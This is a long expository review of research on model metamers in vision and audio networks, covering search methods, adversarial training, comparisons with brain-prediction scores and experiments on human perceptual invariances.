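The method used to search for metamers has little effect on whether a standard network fails the recognition test, but it can greatly change how badly the network fails and how it compares with others. Any search finds only a few of a very large number of metamers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while one of the last layers of ResNet50 has 25,088 activations. Matching that layer imposes at most 25,088 conditions on the image, which leaves at least 125,440 independent directions in which the image can change slightly without affecting the layer.

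A stimulus's set of metamers always has at least one recognizable member, the stimulus itself. Whether people recognize a generated metamer depends on what else the set contains and which members the search tends to find.

### A preference for smooth images

Feather and colleagues normally search for metamers without favoring any kind. When they varied the details of that search, the images looked somewhat different, but people still recognized few of those from late network stages. Metamers from adversarially trained networks look less like noise than those from standard networks. To test whether smoothing alone would bring the same benefit, the researchers also tried a search that favors smooth images.

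They borrowed two penalties from Mahendran and Vedaldi and added them to the mismatch in activations:

mismatch + *λ*₁*R*₁(*x*) + *λ*₂*R*₂(*x*)

The first penalty, *R*₁, is total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For a row of four pixels with the values (0, 1, 0, 1), the penalty is 3. It is 1 for a single sharp edge, (0, 0, 1, 1), and only a third for a gradual ramp from 0 to 1. It therefore discourages speckle, but it also penalizes sharp edges more than blurred ones.

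The second penalty discourages extreme pixel values. It raises each pixel's distance from the average to the sixth power, adds the results and takes the sixth root. One pixel that is 2 units from the average counts as much as 64 pixels that are 1 unit away.

The researchers had to tune the weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ by hand. Strong smoothing spoiled the match at early stages of AlexNet, which preserve fine detail, so they used a weak total-variation penalty for the first two stages, one ten times stronger for the next two, and one a hundred times stronger for the last four. For the other penalty, they chose by eye the weight that seemed to help recognition most. The images were still rather grey, so they added a condition in which the search began with steps 16 times longer than usual.

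These choices gave smoothing a good chance to succeed. The 20 participants recognized the smoothed metamers of standard AlexNet better than the unsmoothed ones, with both step sizes (partial eta squared above 0.87). But they recognized metamers from the adversarially trained AlexNet, which the researchers had made without smoothing, better still (partial eta squared above 0.81), and they recognized the smoothed metamers far less well than natural images.

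The smoothed metamers also tended to match the reference activations less closely, because the search had to optimize for smoothness as well as for the match. Part of the improvement in recognition could therefore be due to the images not being quite metamers. The trade-off also suggests that smooth, closely matching metamers of a standard network are hard to find, even though the reference photograph itself is one.

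Feather and colleagues leave such penalties out of their main experiments, which test the network on its own. For sound, it isn't obvious what the penalty should be. They suggest these penalties are one reason neuroscientists paid little attention to the problem for so long. Computer scientists had published many pictures of what networks represent, but had often constrained them to look natural.

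### Three searches compared

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why some earlier papers had reported that the late layers of standard networks produce unrecognizable images, while others had reconstructed recognizable ones from the same kind of layer. They argue that the main reason is the choice of loss, and they tested this by running three searches on the same networks. All three searches start from random noise and match the second-to-last layer. Their losses differ only in the term added to the mismatch.

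The plain search adds no further constraints, as in the main experiments of Feather and colleagues. The second search favours natural-looking images. The researchers tried several methods for this and report the one that gave the best-looking results. It requires the activations to match even after random changes to the image's colours, size and orientation. Fine speckle rarely survives such changes, so the search has to use larger patterns.

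The third search, which the researchers call "adversarial", looks for an image that matches the reference inside the network but looks as different from it as possible. This search is separate from adversarial training. People can't rate how different the two images look at every step, so the search uses LPIPS, an automatic measure of perceptual distance. LPIPS compares two images through the early layers of an image network, which its developers adjusted to fit human judgments of similarity.

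People judged only the images from the plain search. In one task, a worker saw a metamer and chose whether it looked more like the reference or the noise from which the search had started. In the other, the worker matched metamers to three photographs, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Random photographs are often easy to tell apart, so for ImageNet the researchers added a harder version with three similar photographs. Three workers completed each survey of 100 images. The table gives the results for networks trained on ImageNet. Adversarial training used L2 perturbations of size 3.

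| Network | Chose the reference over the noise | Matched to one of three photographs | Same, with similar photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 93.2% | 96.0% | 87.8% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 95.5% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| ResNet50, standard | 5.3% | 38.4% | not tested |
| ResNet18, standard | 0% | 33.3% | not tested |
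| VGG16, standard | 0% | 34.0% | not tested |

In the first task, someone who saw no resemblance to either image would choose the reference about half the time, so scores near zero show that people matched the standard networks' metamers to the starting noise. The standard ResNet50 scored 5.3 percent, but that mean and its spread are possible only if two of the three workers never chose the reference and the third chose it 16 percent of the time.

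The gap between 99.5 and 5.3 percent is large, but both matching tasks are easier than naming an object. A blurred brown shape is closer to a photograph of a bear than to random noise, even if nobody could name the shape unaided. Even in the harder version of the task, the photograph is still on the screen. That may be why adversarially trained networks score almost perfectly here, while people in the experiments of Feather and colleagues failed to recognize many of these networks' late-stage metamers.

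### What the hostile search found

To compare all three searches, Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS instead of people for the first task. An image counts as a success if its LPIPS distance to the reference is smaller than its distance to the starting noise. They ran the hostile search twice, the second time from much fainter noise.

| Network | Plain search | Natural-looking search | Hostile search | Hostile search, fainter noise |
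|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 51% | 46% | 14% | 3.5% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 42% | 47% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 56% | 56% | 11% | 4.5% |
| ResNet50, standard | 0% | 16% | 0% | 3.5% |
| ResNet18, standard | 0% | 17% | 0% | 3% |
| VGG16, standard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Two of the standard networks scored better with the natural-looking search than with the plain search, but VGG16 did not. The hostile search removed most of the advantage of adversarial training, and nearly all of it when the noise was fainter. If these scores reflect what people would see, adversarially trained networks have many metamers that look nothing like the reference, and the plain search seldom finds them.

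A hostile search is fair by the logic of the recognition test, because the prediction covers every metamer and a counterexample counts however someone found it. But its results are much less useful for comparing networks, because nearly all networks score close to zero. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend the plain search for comparisons, and take the hostile result as a sign of how much networks could still improve.

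The evidence for the hostile result is weaker than it looks, because LPIPS was used both to shape the images and to score them. The search increases an image's LPIPS distance from the reference, and the image fails if that distance is larger than its LPIPS distance from the noise. LPIPS is a neural network, and a search that follows its gradient could exploit the network's weaknesses, so an image might have a large LPIPS distance from the reference even though people still see the resemblance. The researchers print an example from the adversarially trained ResNet50 that looks nothing like its reference, so the search can work as intended, but one example doesn't show how often it does.

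LPIPS is also much stricter than people. For the adversarially trained ResNet50, it rated only about half of the plain metamers as closer to the reference, while people did so for 99.5 percent. The LPIPS score is an average over four versions whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for this network. The true figure for people under the hostile search could therefore be well above 14 percent.

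Nanda and colleagues defend LPIPS on the grounds that it ranks networks much as people do. It separates standard networks from adversarially trained ones, and it put four adversarially trained networks for CIFAR10 in the same order as people did, but not the three for ImageNet. In the first task, people did best with ResNet50, while LPIPS did best with VGG16. These comparisons all used the plain search, so they can't show that LPIPS is reliable on images designed to be far apart according to LPIPS.

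The hostile images may also match the reference's activations less closely, because the search for them has two aims, as the smoothness experiment did, and could have given up some of the match to meet the other aim. Nanda and colleagues say that all their searches produced activations very similar to the reference's, but a check against unrelated pairs of natural images, like the one Feather and colleagues apply, would show how serious the problem is.

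### Architecture and training under the plain search

The choice of search also affects conclusions about which networks are best. On CIFAR10, adversarially trained VGG16 and ResNet18 were almost equally accurate on ordinary images and almost equally robust, with 48 and 51 percent accuracy under attack. But people judged 96 percent of ResNet18's plain metamers to be closer to the reference than to the noise, compared with 39 percent of VGG16's. The two versions of AlexNet also had similar robustness but very different metamers.

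Under LPIPS, the plain search gave 63 percent for ResNet18 and 0.3 percent for VGG16, while the natural-looking search gave 79 and 41 percent. Adversarial training therefore appears to have done nothing for VGG16 if only the plain search is used, but the network looks moderately good if only the natural-looking search is used.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that side branches help residual networks learn human-like invariances. The evidence for this is narrow. VGG16 also did badly on CIFAR10 with two other forms of robust training, but they found no such gap between architectures on CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes, or on ImageNet. In the first task of the ImageNet survey, people did slightly better with VGG16 than with ResNet18. The two networks also differ in ways other than their side branches.

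Other details of training also mattered, at least as measured by LPIPS. Ordinary variations of the training images, such as flips and changes of colour, raised the score of the adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 from 30 to 77 percent, but didn't improve the scores of standard networks. The ImageNet comparison used a form of adversarial training that requires less computation, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. ResNet50 scored 0 percent with or without the variations. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training of ResNet50 with the same limit consistently made its metamers easier for people to recognize, so either the training that requires less computation is less effective or LPIPS missed an improvement that people would notice.

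Another experiment combined adversarial perturbations with contrastive training, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to represent versions of one image similarly and different images differently. Each perturbation was the small change to an image that moved its activations furthest. The combination gave ResNet18 the best LPIPS scores of any method on CIFAR10 in the early and middle parts of training, including adversarial training with labels. This may be because these perturbations act directly on the activations that the metamers match, while ordinary adversarial training targets the network's final answer. But the same network scored 0 percent under the hostile search.

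### Searching without gradients

Every search described so far follows the network's gradient. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that doesn't need the gradient. They designed it partly for experiments on living brains, where researchers can record how neurons respond to an image but can't calculate how changing each pixel would affect the response.

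The method picks one unit, usually the final-layer unit that detects a category such as "cup". It then searches for images that keep this unit's activation close to its value for a reference image (the "squeeze") but differ as much as possible from the reference at an earlier stage (the "stretch"). The researchers applied the stretch at the pixels, at a middle layer or at a late layer.

The search represents each image as 4,096 numbers, which a second network, the generator, turns into a picture. In each round, the program makes 50 images, scores them on both aims and ranks them. One image beats another if it is better on one aim and no worse on the other. If two images tie, the one whose activation is closer to the target ranks higher. The program uses the best 30 percent to choose where to search next, and it stops after at most 500 rounds.

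To illustrate the ranking, suppose images A and B each change the unit's activation by 10 percent, but A is 200 units from the reference and B is 250. Image C is 300 units away and changes the activation by 30 percent. B ranks above A because it is farther away for the same change. Neither B nor C is better on both measures, so the one that preserves the activation better, B, ranks first.

Stretch-and-Squeeze images are not model metamers in the usual sense, because the method controls only one activation, and loosely, whereas a metamer of ResNet50's late layer has to match 25,088. When Tausani and colleagues stretched the pixels of images for an adversarially trained ResNet50, the chosen unit's activation fell by 34 percent on average but remained higher than it is for nearly all natural images. Other category units can respond even more strongly, so the network may label the image differently.

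Stretching at the pixels mostly changed the images' brightness and contrast. Stretching at the middle layer changed their texture and colour, and stretching at the late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people then classified the images into 12 categories. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, a sixth of the time Feather and colleagues allowed, followed by noise. People recognized images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the standard one. They recognized the adversarially trained network's images best when these were stretched at the pixels and worst when they were stretched at the late layer. The standard network's images were easiest to recognize when stretched at the late layer, so the gap between the two networks narrowed with depth.

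That trend for the standard network is the opposite of the one for metamers. To compare the methods directly, Tausani and colleagues made gradient-based metamers of the same 120 photographs using Feather and colleagues' code. Twelve other networks, six standard and six adversarially trained, classified these metamers, but people did not. The table shows how often these networks chose the right category. Guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time.

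| Images | Standard judges | Adversarially trained judges |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50: late-layer metamers | 31% | 12% |
| Standard ResNet50: stretched at the pixels | 40% | 22% |
| Standard ResNet50: stretched at the late layer | 78% | 64% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50: late-layer metamers | 99% | 99% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50: stretched at the pixels | 84% | 94% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50: stretched at the late layer | 72% | 89% |

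Someone who used only metamers would conclude that adversarial training had transformed the late layers. With only images stretched at the late layer, the adversarially trained network would have a much smaller advantage when the judges were adversarially trained, and would do slightly worse than the standard network when the judges were standard.

Tausani and colleagues attribute the difference to how far from the reference each method searches. A metamer search minimizes the distance from the reference at the matched layer, while their method maximizes it. At the late layer of the adversarially trained network, metamers were about 8 units from their references, other photographs of the same class were 239 units away, and the stretched images were 406.

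The standard network's late-layer metamers were poor matches. They were 357 units from their references, hardly closer than other photographs of the same class (385 units), and Feather and colleagues' checks might have excluded many of them. The low scores for the standard network's metamers in this table are therefore weak evidence about its invariances, though they agree with the earlier experiments, in which the matches were generally good.

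The generator is a more serious complication. It was trained on natural images, and Tausani and colleagues acknowledge that it is strongly biased towards them, although they call their method unbiased. The images for the standard network lacked the fine, noise-like patterns that usually appear in images made to excite its units, and the researchers attribute this to the generator too. This is a stronger form of the problem with smoothness penalties, because if the generator can hardly produce noise, people will see fewer noise-like images regardless of what the network ignores.

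The downward trend for the adversarially trained network may also depend on its training, which used L2 perturbations in the main results. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a ResNet50 trained on L-infinity perturbations, other networks with that training recognized its images at least as well after stretching at later layers. No people took part in that comparison.

### The set or the path?

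Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. This can't explain why people fail to recognize late-stage metamers, since each unrecognizable one shows that the network has an invariance people don't share. But it could distort comparisons between networks if the search is more likely to find one network's idiosyncratic invariances than another's. They knew of no reason to think this happens but saw no obvious way to rule it out.

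Adversarial training provides a possible reason. The gradient that guides the search is an image showing how each pixel should change to improve the match. It tends to look like speckle in a standard network, but often resembles parts of objects in an adversarially trained one. Researchers call these object-like gradients "perceptually aligned". Nanda and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton titled "Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?" Thousands of object-like changes will tend to add up to an image that looks like an object, so people might recognize it even if most of the network's other metamers are unrecognizable.

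A made-up example shows that this can happen even when two networks have the same metamers. Suppose a stimulus is a pair of numbers, and people see a bear whenever *x*₁ is above 0.5. The reference is (1, 0). Network A's stage outputs the larger of *x*₁ and *x*₂, and network B's stage outputs the larger of *x*₁ and *x*₂³. Both stages output 1 exactly when the larger number in the pair is 1, as it is in the reference, so the networks have the same metamers. The search starts from faint noise, (0.02, 0.1).

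| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Values compared at the start | 0.02 and 0.1 | 0.02 and 0.001 |
| Input that the gradient changes | *x*₂ | *x*₁ |
| Metamer found | (0.02, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| What people see | no bear | a bear |

If both starting values vary at random between 0 and 0.1, the search finds a recognizable metamer about half the time for A and more than 99 percent of the time for B. But (0.02, 1) is also a metamer of B. An experimenter would conclude that B has more human-like invariances for this reference, even though the models differ only in how the search reaches their metamers.

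Real adversarially trained networks probably differ from standard ones in both ways. People recognized more of the Stretch-and-Squeeze images from the adversarially trained network even though the method uses no gradients, which suggests the advantage doesn't come from gradients alone. But those images preserve only one unit's activation, and the generator made all of them look more natural.

Nanda and colleagues also repeated their first survey task with random noise, which contains no object, as the reference. For the adversarially trained ResNet50, people chose the reference over the starting noise 71 percent of the time when the two were the same kind of noise, and 94 percent when the reference was brighter and had more contrast. A gradient that only produced objects would not have reproduced these references, so the stage must keep more than object parts. But the scores for ResNet18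 and VGG16 with the same kind of noise were only about 30 percent, so this may not be true of adversarially trained networks in general.

The hostile search suggests the opposite, since nearly all of its images were unlike the reference according to LPIPS. The transfer experiments can't resolve this, because the other networks were tested on the same images as people, generated using the same gradients.

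A hostile search with human judges would be a better test. The researchers would use one measure of difference to push the images away from the reference, check that the network's responses to them still matched at the chosen stage, and ask people to name what they saw. If people still recognized many more metamers from the adversarially trained network than from the standard one, the path of the ordinary search could not fully explain the difference. If they recognized almost none from either, adversarial training would mainly have changed which metamers are easy to find.

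It would also help to sample the set without starting from noise. A program could start at the reference photograph, which is a perfect metamer for both networks, and take small random steps in directions that leave the stage's activations unchanged, correcting any drift, instead of following either network's gradient. After the program had moved the same distance for each network, people would try to name the resulting images. The distance would have to be long, because people can still recognize an object through a little random noise, and even a long walk might miss large parts of the set. But if images from the standard network turned into noise while those from the adversarially trained network stayed recognizable, the difference would lie in the metamers themselves.

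## What does the test show about a network as a model of human perception?

A network that fails the metamer test can't be a complete model of how people recognize objects or words, however well it predicts brain activity. When Feather and colleagues ran their first image experiment, the five standard networks they tested were 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th in a public ranking of how well networks predict the responses of neurons. People recognized metamers from the last stages of all five at close to chance.

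Neuroscientists rely heavily on how well a network predicts brain responses when they decide whether to use it as a model of the senses, so it matters whether the metamer test provides information that this measure doesn't.

### Predicting brain responses

The ranking comes from Brain-Score, a platform that compares networks with recordings from the brains of macaque monkeys. Most of its comparisons use regression. Researchers show a monkey images and record how strongly each neuron responds, then run the same images through a network and record the activations of one stage. A program finds the weighted sum of activations that best reproduces each neuron's responses to some of the images. It then uses the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining images, and the score reflects how much of the variation in those responses it predicts.

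Feather and colleagues obtained scores for how well 26 vision networks matched four areas of the monkey's visual pathway: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late area important for recognizing objects. For each network and area, they chose the best-fitting stage with one set of recordings and scored it with another. They compared this score with how often people recognized metamers from the same stage. The scores for V2, V4 and IT all came from regression, which predicts responses to particular images, but 22 of the 23 benchmarks for V1 compare the overall distribution of response properties.

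For hearing, the researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. It measures these changes in small volumes of tissue called voxels. Eight people had listened to 165 two-second sounds, including speech, music, animal calls and machines. The researchers averaged each unit's activation over the length of a sound. For each voxel, they fitted weights on the units using 83 sounds, then used those weights to predict the voxel's response to the other 82. A stage can have far more than 83 units, so they used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

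Neither comparison showed a significant link with metamers. In vision, the rank correlations were modest for V4 and IT, and none of the four areas had a significant correlation after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. In hearing, the correlation across 17 networks was −0.06 over all auditory voxels. It was 0.58 among voxels selective for speech, but this was not significant after correction (*P* = 0.08). Feather and colleagues reached similar conclusions for hearing with a method that needs no fitted weights and checks whether pairs of sounds that produce dissimilar network activations also produce dissimilar brain responses.

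Noise in the measurements can hide a correlation, so Feather and colleagues also estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation expected given how reliable each measure is. For IT, the reliability was 0.97 for metamer recognizability and 0.87 for Brain-Score. The ceiling is their geometric mean, √(0.97 × 0.87), or about 0.92. In hearing, the ceilings ranged from 0.78 for the speech voxels to 0.87. The observed correlations were well below these ceilings, and the researchers conclude that how well a model predicts brain responses does not explain most of the variation in metamer recognizability.

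These samples are too small to show that the two measures are unrelated. After correction, a correlation had to reach about 0.48 to be significant across 26 networks and four areas, and about 0.61 across 17 networks and five sets of voxels. If the true correlation were 0.5, the comparison would fail to detect it about half the time in vision and about 70 percent of the time in hearing. The uncorrected 95 percent confidence interval for the speech voxels runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, which includes the noise ceiling. But the speech result was one of five and drew attention because it stood out, and results selected this way tend to overestimate the true correlation.

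Another weakness of the Brain-Score comparison is that the networks' scores were fairly similar, and a correlation is hard to detect when one measure hardly varies. The estimate of Brain-Score's reliability came from scores in an earlier paper. If the networks in that paper differed more from one another than these 26 did, the real ceiling is lower than 0.92.

Some networks predict brain responses about as well as any available network and still have metamers that people can't recognize. This is reason enough to use both tests, even if their results are correlated.

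### What a good prediction can hide

Regression can give a network a high score even if the network discards something that the brain keeps. Suppose a neuron's response is the sum of how much fur texture an image contains and how closely the outline in it resembles a bear's, and that these two quantities rise and fall together in photographs. If a network stage keeps only the texture, the regression doubles the texture's weight to make up for the missing outline.

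| Image | Texture | Outline | Neuron's response | Prediction (2 × texture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a bear | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Photograph of a clock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metamer of the bear: fur without the outline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The prediction is perfect for every photograph and fails only for the metamer. Testing the prediction on held-out photographs doesn't reveal the error, because texture and outline go together in those too. A researcher would have to record the neuron's response to the metamer.

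The comparison for hearing could also miss differences in timing. The researchers averaged the activations over two seconds and had only one brain image for each presentation of a sound. A stage could therefore lose the order of sounds within a word, which is the main difference between "cat" and "tack", and still predict the voxels well. Listeners in the metamer experiment would notice the loss because they had to name the word.

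### What failing and passing mean

When people can't recognize a stage's metamers, the information in that stage isn't enough to explain how people recognize things. The brain might still contain that information alongside other information. Feather and colleagues give the example of statistics that describe a sound by averages over time. There is considerable evidence that human hearing uses such averages, but speech metamers that match only these statistics are unrecognizable, so listeners also use something else to recognize words.

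A network that fails the test can still be useful for predicting how people will respond to ordinary images and sounds. Networks trained to recognize objects or speech, locate sounds or judge pitch often make judgments similar to people's about these stimuli.

The hidden invariances matter more when someone uses the network to design a stimulus. An engineer might remove noise from a recording by adjusting it until the network's activations match those for clean speech. If the network ignores differences that listeners hear, the activations can match while the speech still sounds wrong. Feather and colleagues expect this problem to limit the use of such networks for enhancing sounds and images.

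Passing the test proves much less than failing it, since a system that copies its input passes without recognizing anything. Such a system would score badly on the older measures, because a copy of the pixels doesn't identify the object in an image, and a weighted sum of pixels is a poor predictor of neurons that respond to whole objects. A pass is meaningful when a network also scores well on those measures, and it makes it less likely that the good scores depend on regularities in natural stimuli.

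### Could people have individual invariances too?

Each person might also have invariances that other people don't share. Each person's brain develops separately, just as each network trains separately, so one person's metamers might look like noise to someone else. If so, unrecognizable metamers would be a normal feature of recognition systems rather than a difference between networks and people. Feather and colleagues raise this objection and note that it is difficult to test, because generating a person's metamers would require a kind of access to the brain's internal responses that nobody has.

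Colour vision shows that people can differ in this way. Someone who lacks one of the three types of cone accepts colour matches that other people reject. If a light is described at 31 wavelengths, that person can change it in 29 independent ways without noticing, instead of 28. But this difference is much smaller than one that would make a bear look like noise.

Feather and colleagues reply that a recognition system doesn't need all of the networks' idiosyncratic invariances, because adversarial training and reduced aliasing removed some of them. This doesn't show that people avoid those invariances. Even the improved networks had many late-stage metamers that people couldn't recognize, so they don't show that a system can recognize objects well without any idiosyncratic invariances.

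The agreement among people is some evidence against the objection. Some late-stage metamers from an adversarially trained network were recognized by everyone, and others by no one. If people ignored very different things, one person should often have recognized a metamer that looked like noise to another. The evidence is limited because people would agree on the clearest and least clear images even if they differed on the rest.

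If the objection is correct, the fair standard for a network would be how well one person recognizes another person's metamers, rather than perfect recognition. Nobody has measured how well people would do. The network would still be wrong about the people in the experiment, who couldn't see a bear in an image that it represents as a bear.

### Images that people disagree about

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, looked directly for differences between people. They made images of handwritten digits that lie on networks' decision boundaries, where the classification changes from one digit to another. For example, a single classifier rated some images as equally likely to be "3" or "7", while other images were confidently classified as "3" by one classifier and "7" by another. To keep the images realistic, they used a diffusion model,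 a network that turns noise into pictures in many small steps.

The experiment had 400 participants, 154 of whom were excluded for doing badly on attention checks. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. For most images, at least 80 percent of the answers were one of the two intended digits, although people often strongly favoured one digit over the other. People disagreed about more than half of the images.

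People can disagree about an ambiguous image without seeing it differently, because a person might answer differently on another day or make a mistake. Each image also received only about six answers on average. The researchers got better evidence that people see differently by tuning networks to each person's answers. Tuning a network to the whole group improved its predictions by about 20 percent, and further tuning to one person added about 5 percent on that person's images. The individual tuning helped for 241 of the 246 people. Random mistakes wouldn't produce this gain, though a habit such as favouring a certain digit when unsure could account for part of it.

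The researchers then used pairs of individually tuned networks to design images that two particular people would read differently. Eighteen new participants formed 18 pairs, and each pair saw about 180 of these images. The share of images on which the two people split between the two intended digits rose by about 3 percent compared with the original images. Among those splits, the share in which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 percent. The networks had learned something about each person, but only enough to influence their answers modestly.

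Wei and colleagues did most of this work with digits and reported consistent results for natural images. They acknowledge that their images can't capture some differences between people, such as cultural ones.

These results show that people differ in where they draw the line between similar categories, but an image on that decision boundary is not a metamer. Two people who disagree about whether an untidy digit is a 3 or a 5 may agree on every clear digit, and may both find noise unrecognizable. For the objection to hold, people would have to differ much more, with one person seeing a clear object where another sees nothing recognizable.

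### Finding human metamers directly

An experimenter can start with a photograph and find out how far it can change before a person notices, instead of generating a metamer from a network and asking whether people accept it. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) describes a way to do this while the person is taking part in the experiment. The name stands for multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration.

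Their method still uses a network, but only to choose the directions in which the photograph changes. The network is an adversarially trained ResNet50. For a chosen layer, the program calculates how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over all positions in the image:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ*F*ⱼₖ

where *F*ᵢₖ is the activation of filter *i* at position *k*. Suppose one filter gives (1, 0, 2) at three positions and another gives (0, 1, 2). Their entry is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4, and it stays 4 if the positions are shuffled in the same way for both filters. The full table of these numbers, called a Gram matrix, therefore describes texture and not arrangement.

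A Gram matrix can have millions of entries, so the researchers used a statistical method to find a few independent patterns of variation across 1,000 photographs. They picked the three most important patterns at each of three layers and changed photographs in both directions along each. They tested every change at 4, 8 and 12 degrees from the centre of gaze, which gave 54 conditions.

In each trial, a participant saw the photograph and the changed version in random order, then one of them again, and said which of the two it was. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a wrong answer. This procedure settles at the size of change where the participant has a 50% chance of answering correctly twice in a row, which corresponds to about 70.7% accuracy on a single trial (0.707² ≈ 0.5). The researchers used this size of change as the boundary of the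 person's metamers. Eight people each completed 25 trials per condition, and the table gives their average thresholds in standard deviations of a pattern across the photographs.

| Layer | 4 degrees | 8 degrees | 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Intermediate | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Last before the classifier | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The units aren't fully comparable between layers, because the patterns capture a different share of the variation in each layer. Kamao and colleagues therefore also compared the images at the threshold with the originals, using one measure of contrast and three automatic measures of similarity. The images from the first layer still differed most. The researchers conclude that the texture statistics of the network's early layer match human vision less well than those of its later layers.

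This need not contradict the metamer test, in which early stages do well and late stages fail, because the two experiments detect opposite faults. The metamer test keeps a stage's activations fixed and measures whether people still recognize the object or word. Kamao and colleagues change a layer's statistics and measure how long people fail to notice. An early layer registers a lot of fine detail that people can't see away from the centre of gaze, so it can fail in their experiment and pass the metamer test. Kamao and colleagues also matched texture statistics instead of the activations themselves, so the two experiments don't test quite the same representation.

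An advantage of the method is that it measures each person's threshold. Across the eight participants, the standard deviation of the thresholds was 10 to 20 percent of the average, and some of that variation must be measurement error. People therefore had roughly similar thresholds along these directions, with no sign of large individual invariances. But the experiment covered only 18 directions, all chosen with the same network, so it would have missed a change in another direction that one person ignored and the others noticed. Kamao and colleagues acknowledge that their directions don't cover all human metamers. They add that a direction estimated from many photographs may describe early vision poorly, because people's sensitivity at that level may depend more on the particular image.

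### Scenes that people remember as the same

*Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) uses "metamer" much more loosely, to mean a generated scene that a person accepts as the one they saw a few seconds earlier. The two pictures might differ obviously side by side, so the test measures what people take from a scene and remember, as well as what they can see.

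Each of 45 participants looked freely at a photograph until their eyes had rested on 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 places. The photograph disappeared for five seconds while a diffusion model generated a new version. The model received detailed features from the places where the person had looked, plus features from a blurred copy of the whole photograph. The person then saw either the original or the new version for 200 milliseconds and answered "same" or "different".

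Participants accepted 29.4 percent of the scenes generated from where they had looked as the original. Twelve other people saw scenes based on randomly chosen places and accepted 27.7 percent. The difference was not significant (*P* = 0.24), so the experiment gives little reason to think that a scene must be based on a person's own gaze to pass as the original.

In another experiment with ten people, the researchers removed one source of information at a time. The table shows how often these participants answered "same".

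| Information given to the model | Scenes accepted as the original |
|---|---|
| Details and blurred scene | 54.5% |
| Blurred scene only | 45.8% |
| Details only | 8.4% |

The blurred scene contributed most, because it preserves the overall layout. But people accepted the same combination of details and blur 54.5 percent of the time here and 29.4 percent in the main experiment, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on who takes part and what else they see. Scenes made from details alone often differed obviously from the original, and seeing them may have made people more willing to accept the better ones. The comparison between conditions is therefore more reliable than any single rate.

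Raina and colleagues also looked for features that predict when people accept a scene. Similarity of meaning was the best predictor, but the best set of features they found explained only 3.9 percent of the variation. They excluded photographs containing people, printed text or clocks because the diffusion model draws these badly.

Researchers could use these scenes to run the model metamer test in reverse, by giving networks the pairs that people accept as the same and checking whether any stage represents them as nearly the same. Raina and colleagues took a step toward this with a version of AlexNet trained on blurred images. People accepted a scene more often when its activations were closer to the original's, and this held at early, middle and late layers.

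### What causes the mismatch?

Feather and colleagues tested two plausible causes and found little support for either. One was training with category labels, since animals and young children mostly learn without them. The researchers made metamers from four self-supervised networks, which also learn without labels. Some of these networks had more recognizable metamers at intermediate stages than networks trained with labels, but recognition approached chance at the last stages, even though self-supervised training explicitly rewards a network for ignoring certain changes. The training doesn't stop the network from also ignoring other changes.

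Another possible cause of the mismatch was that standard networks tend to classify images by texture, while people rely on shape. Training on photographs with altered textures makes networks rely more on shape, so Feather and colleagues tested a ResNet50 and an AlexNet trained this way. These networks' metamers were no easier to recognize than those of the standard versions. The cause of the mismatch must therefore persist when the training labels change and when networks rely more on shape.

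A third possibility is that networks discard too much because they learn only one task. A network trained only to recognize words, for instance, can discard the speaker's voice. The brain may keep both the word and the voice but represent them separately, so that one part can read out the word and another the speaker. Researchers call this separation "untangling".

For example, suppose a stage has two units with activations *w* + *t* and *w* − *t*, where *w* stands for the word and *t* for the speaker. Half their sum is *w*, so a later stage can identify the word whoever is speaking. The activations also preserve the speaker's identity, because half their difference is *t*. If *w* = 3 and *t* = 1, the activations are 4 and 2. No other combination of word and speaker produces both numbers, so the stage is not invariant to the speaker, even though the word identification computed from it is.

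Feather and colleagues support this idea by citing a 2016 study in which Hong, Yamins and colleagues reported that later areas of the visual pathway contain more explicit information than earlier areas about properties of an object other than its category. Training a network on several tasks might encourage the same kind of representation. Such a representation would leave fewer ways to change a stimulus without changing the stage's response, though the network could still discard information that people need but none of its tasks required.

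Combining networks might have a similar effect, because a set of networks treated as one model keeps any information that at least one member keeps. This may explain why *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* got more natural-looking metamers by matching several convolutional networks at once. The study didn't test people, however, and found little benefit with standard transformers.

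### Generative models

The networks in these experiments are discriminative, meaning they estimate how probable each category is for a given image, whereas a generative model estimates how probable the image is for a given category. Feather and colleagues expect the metamers of generative models to be more recognizable to people.

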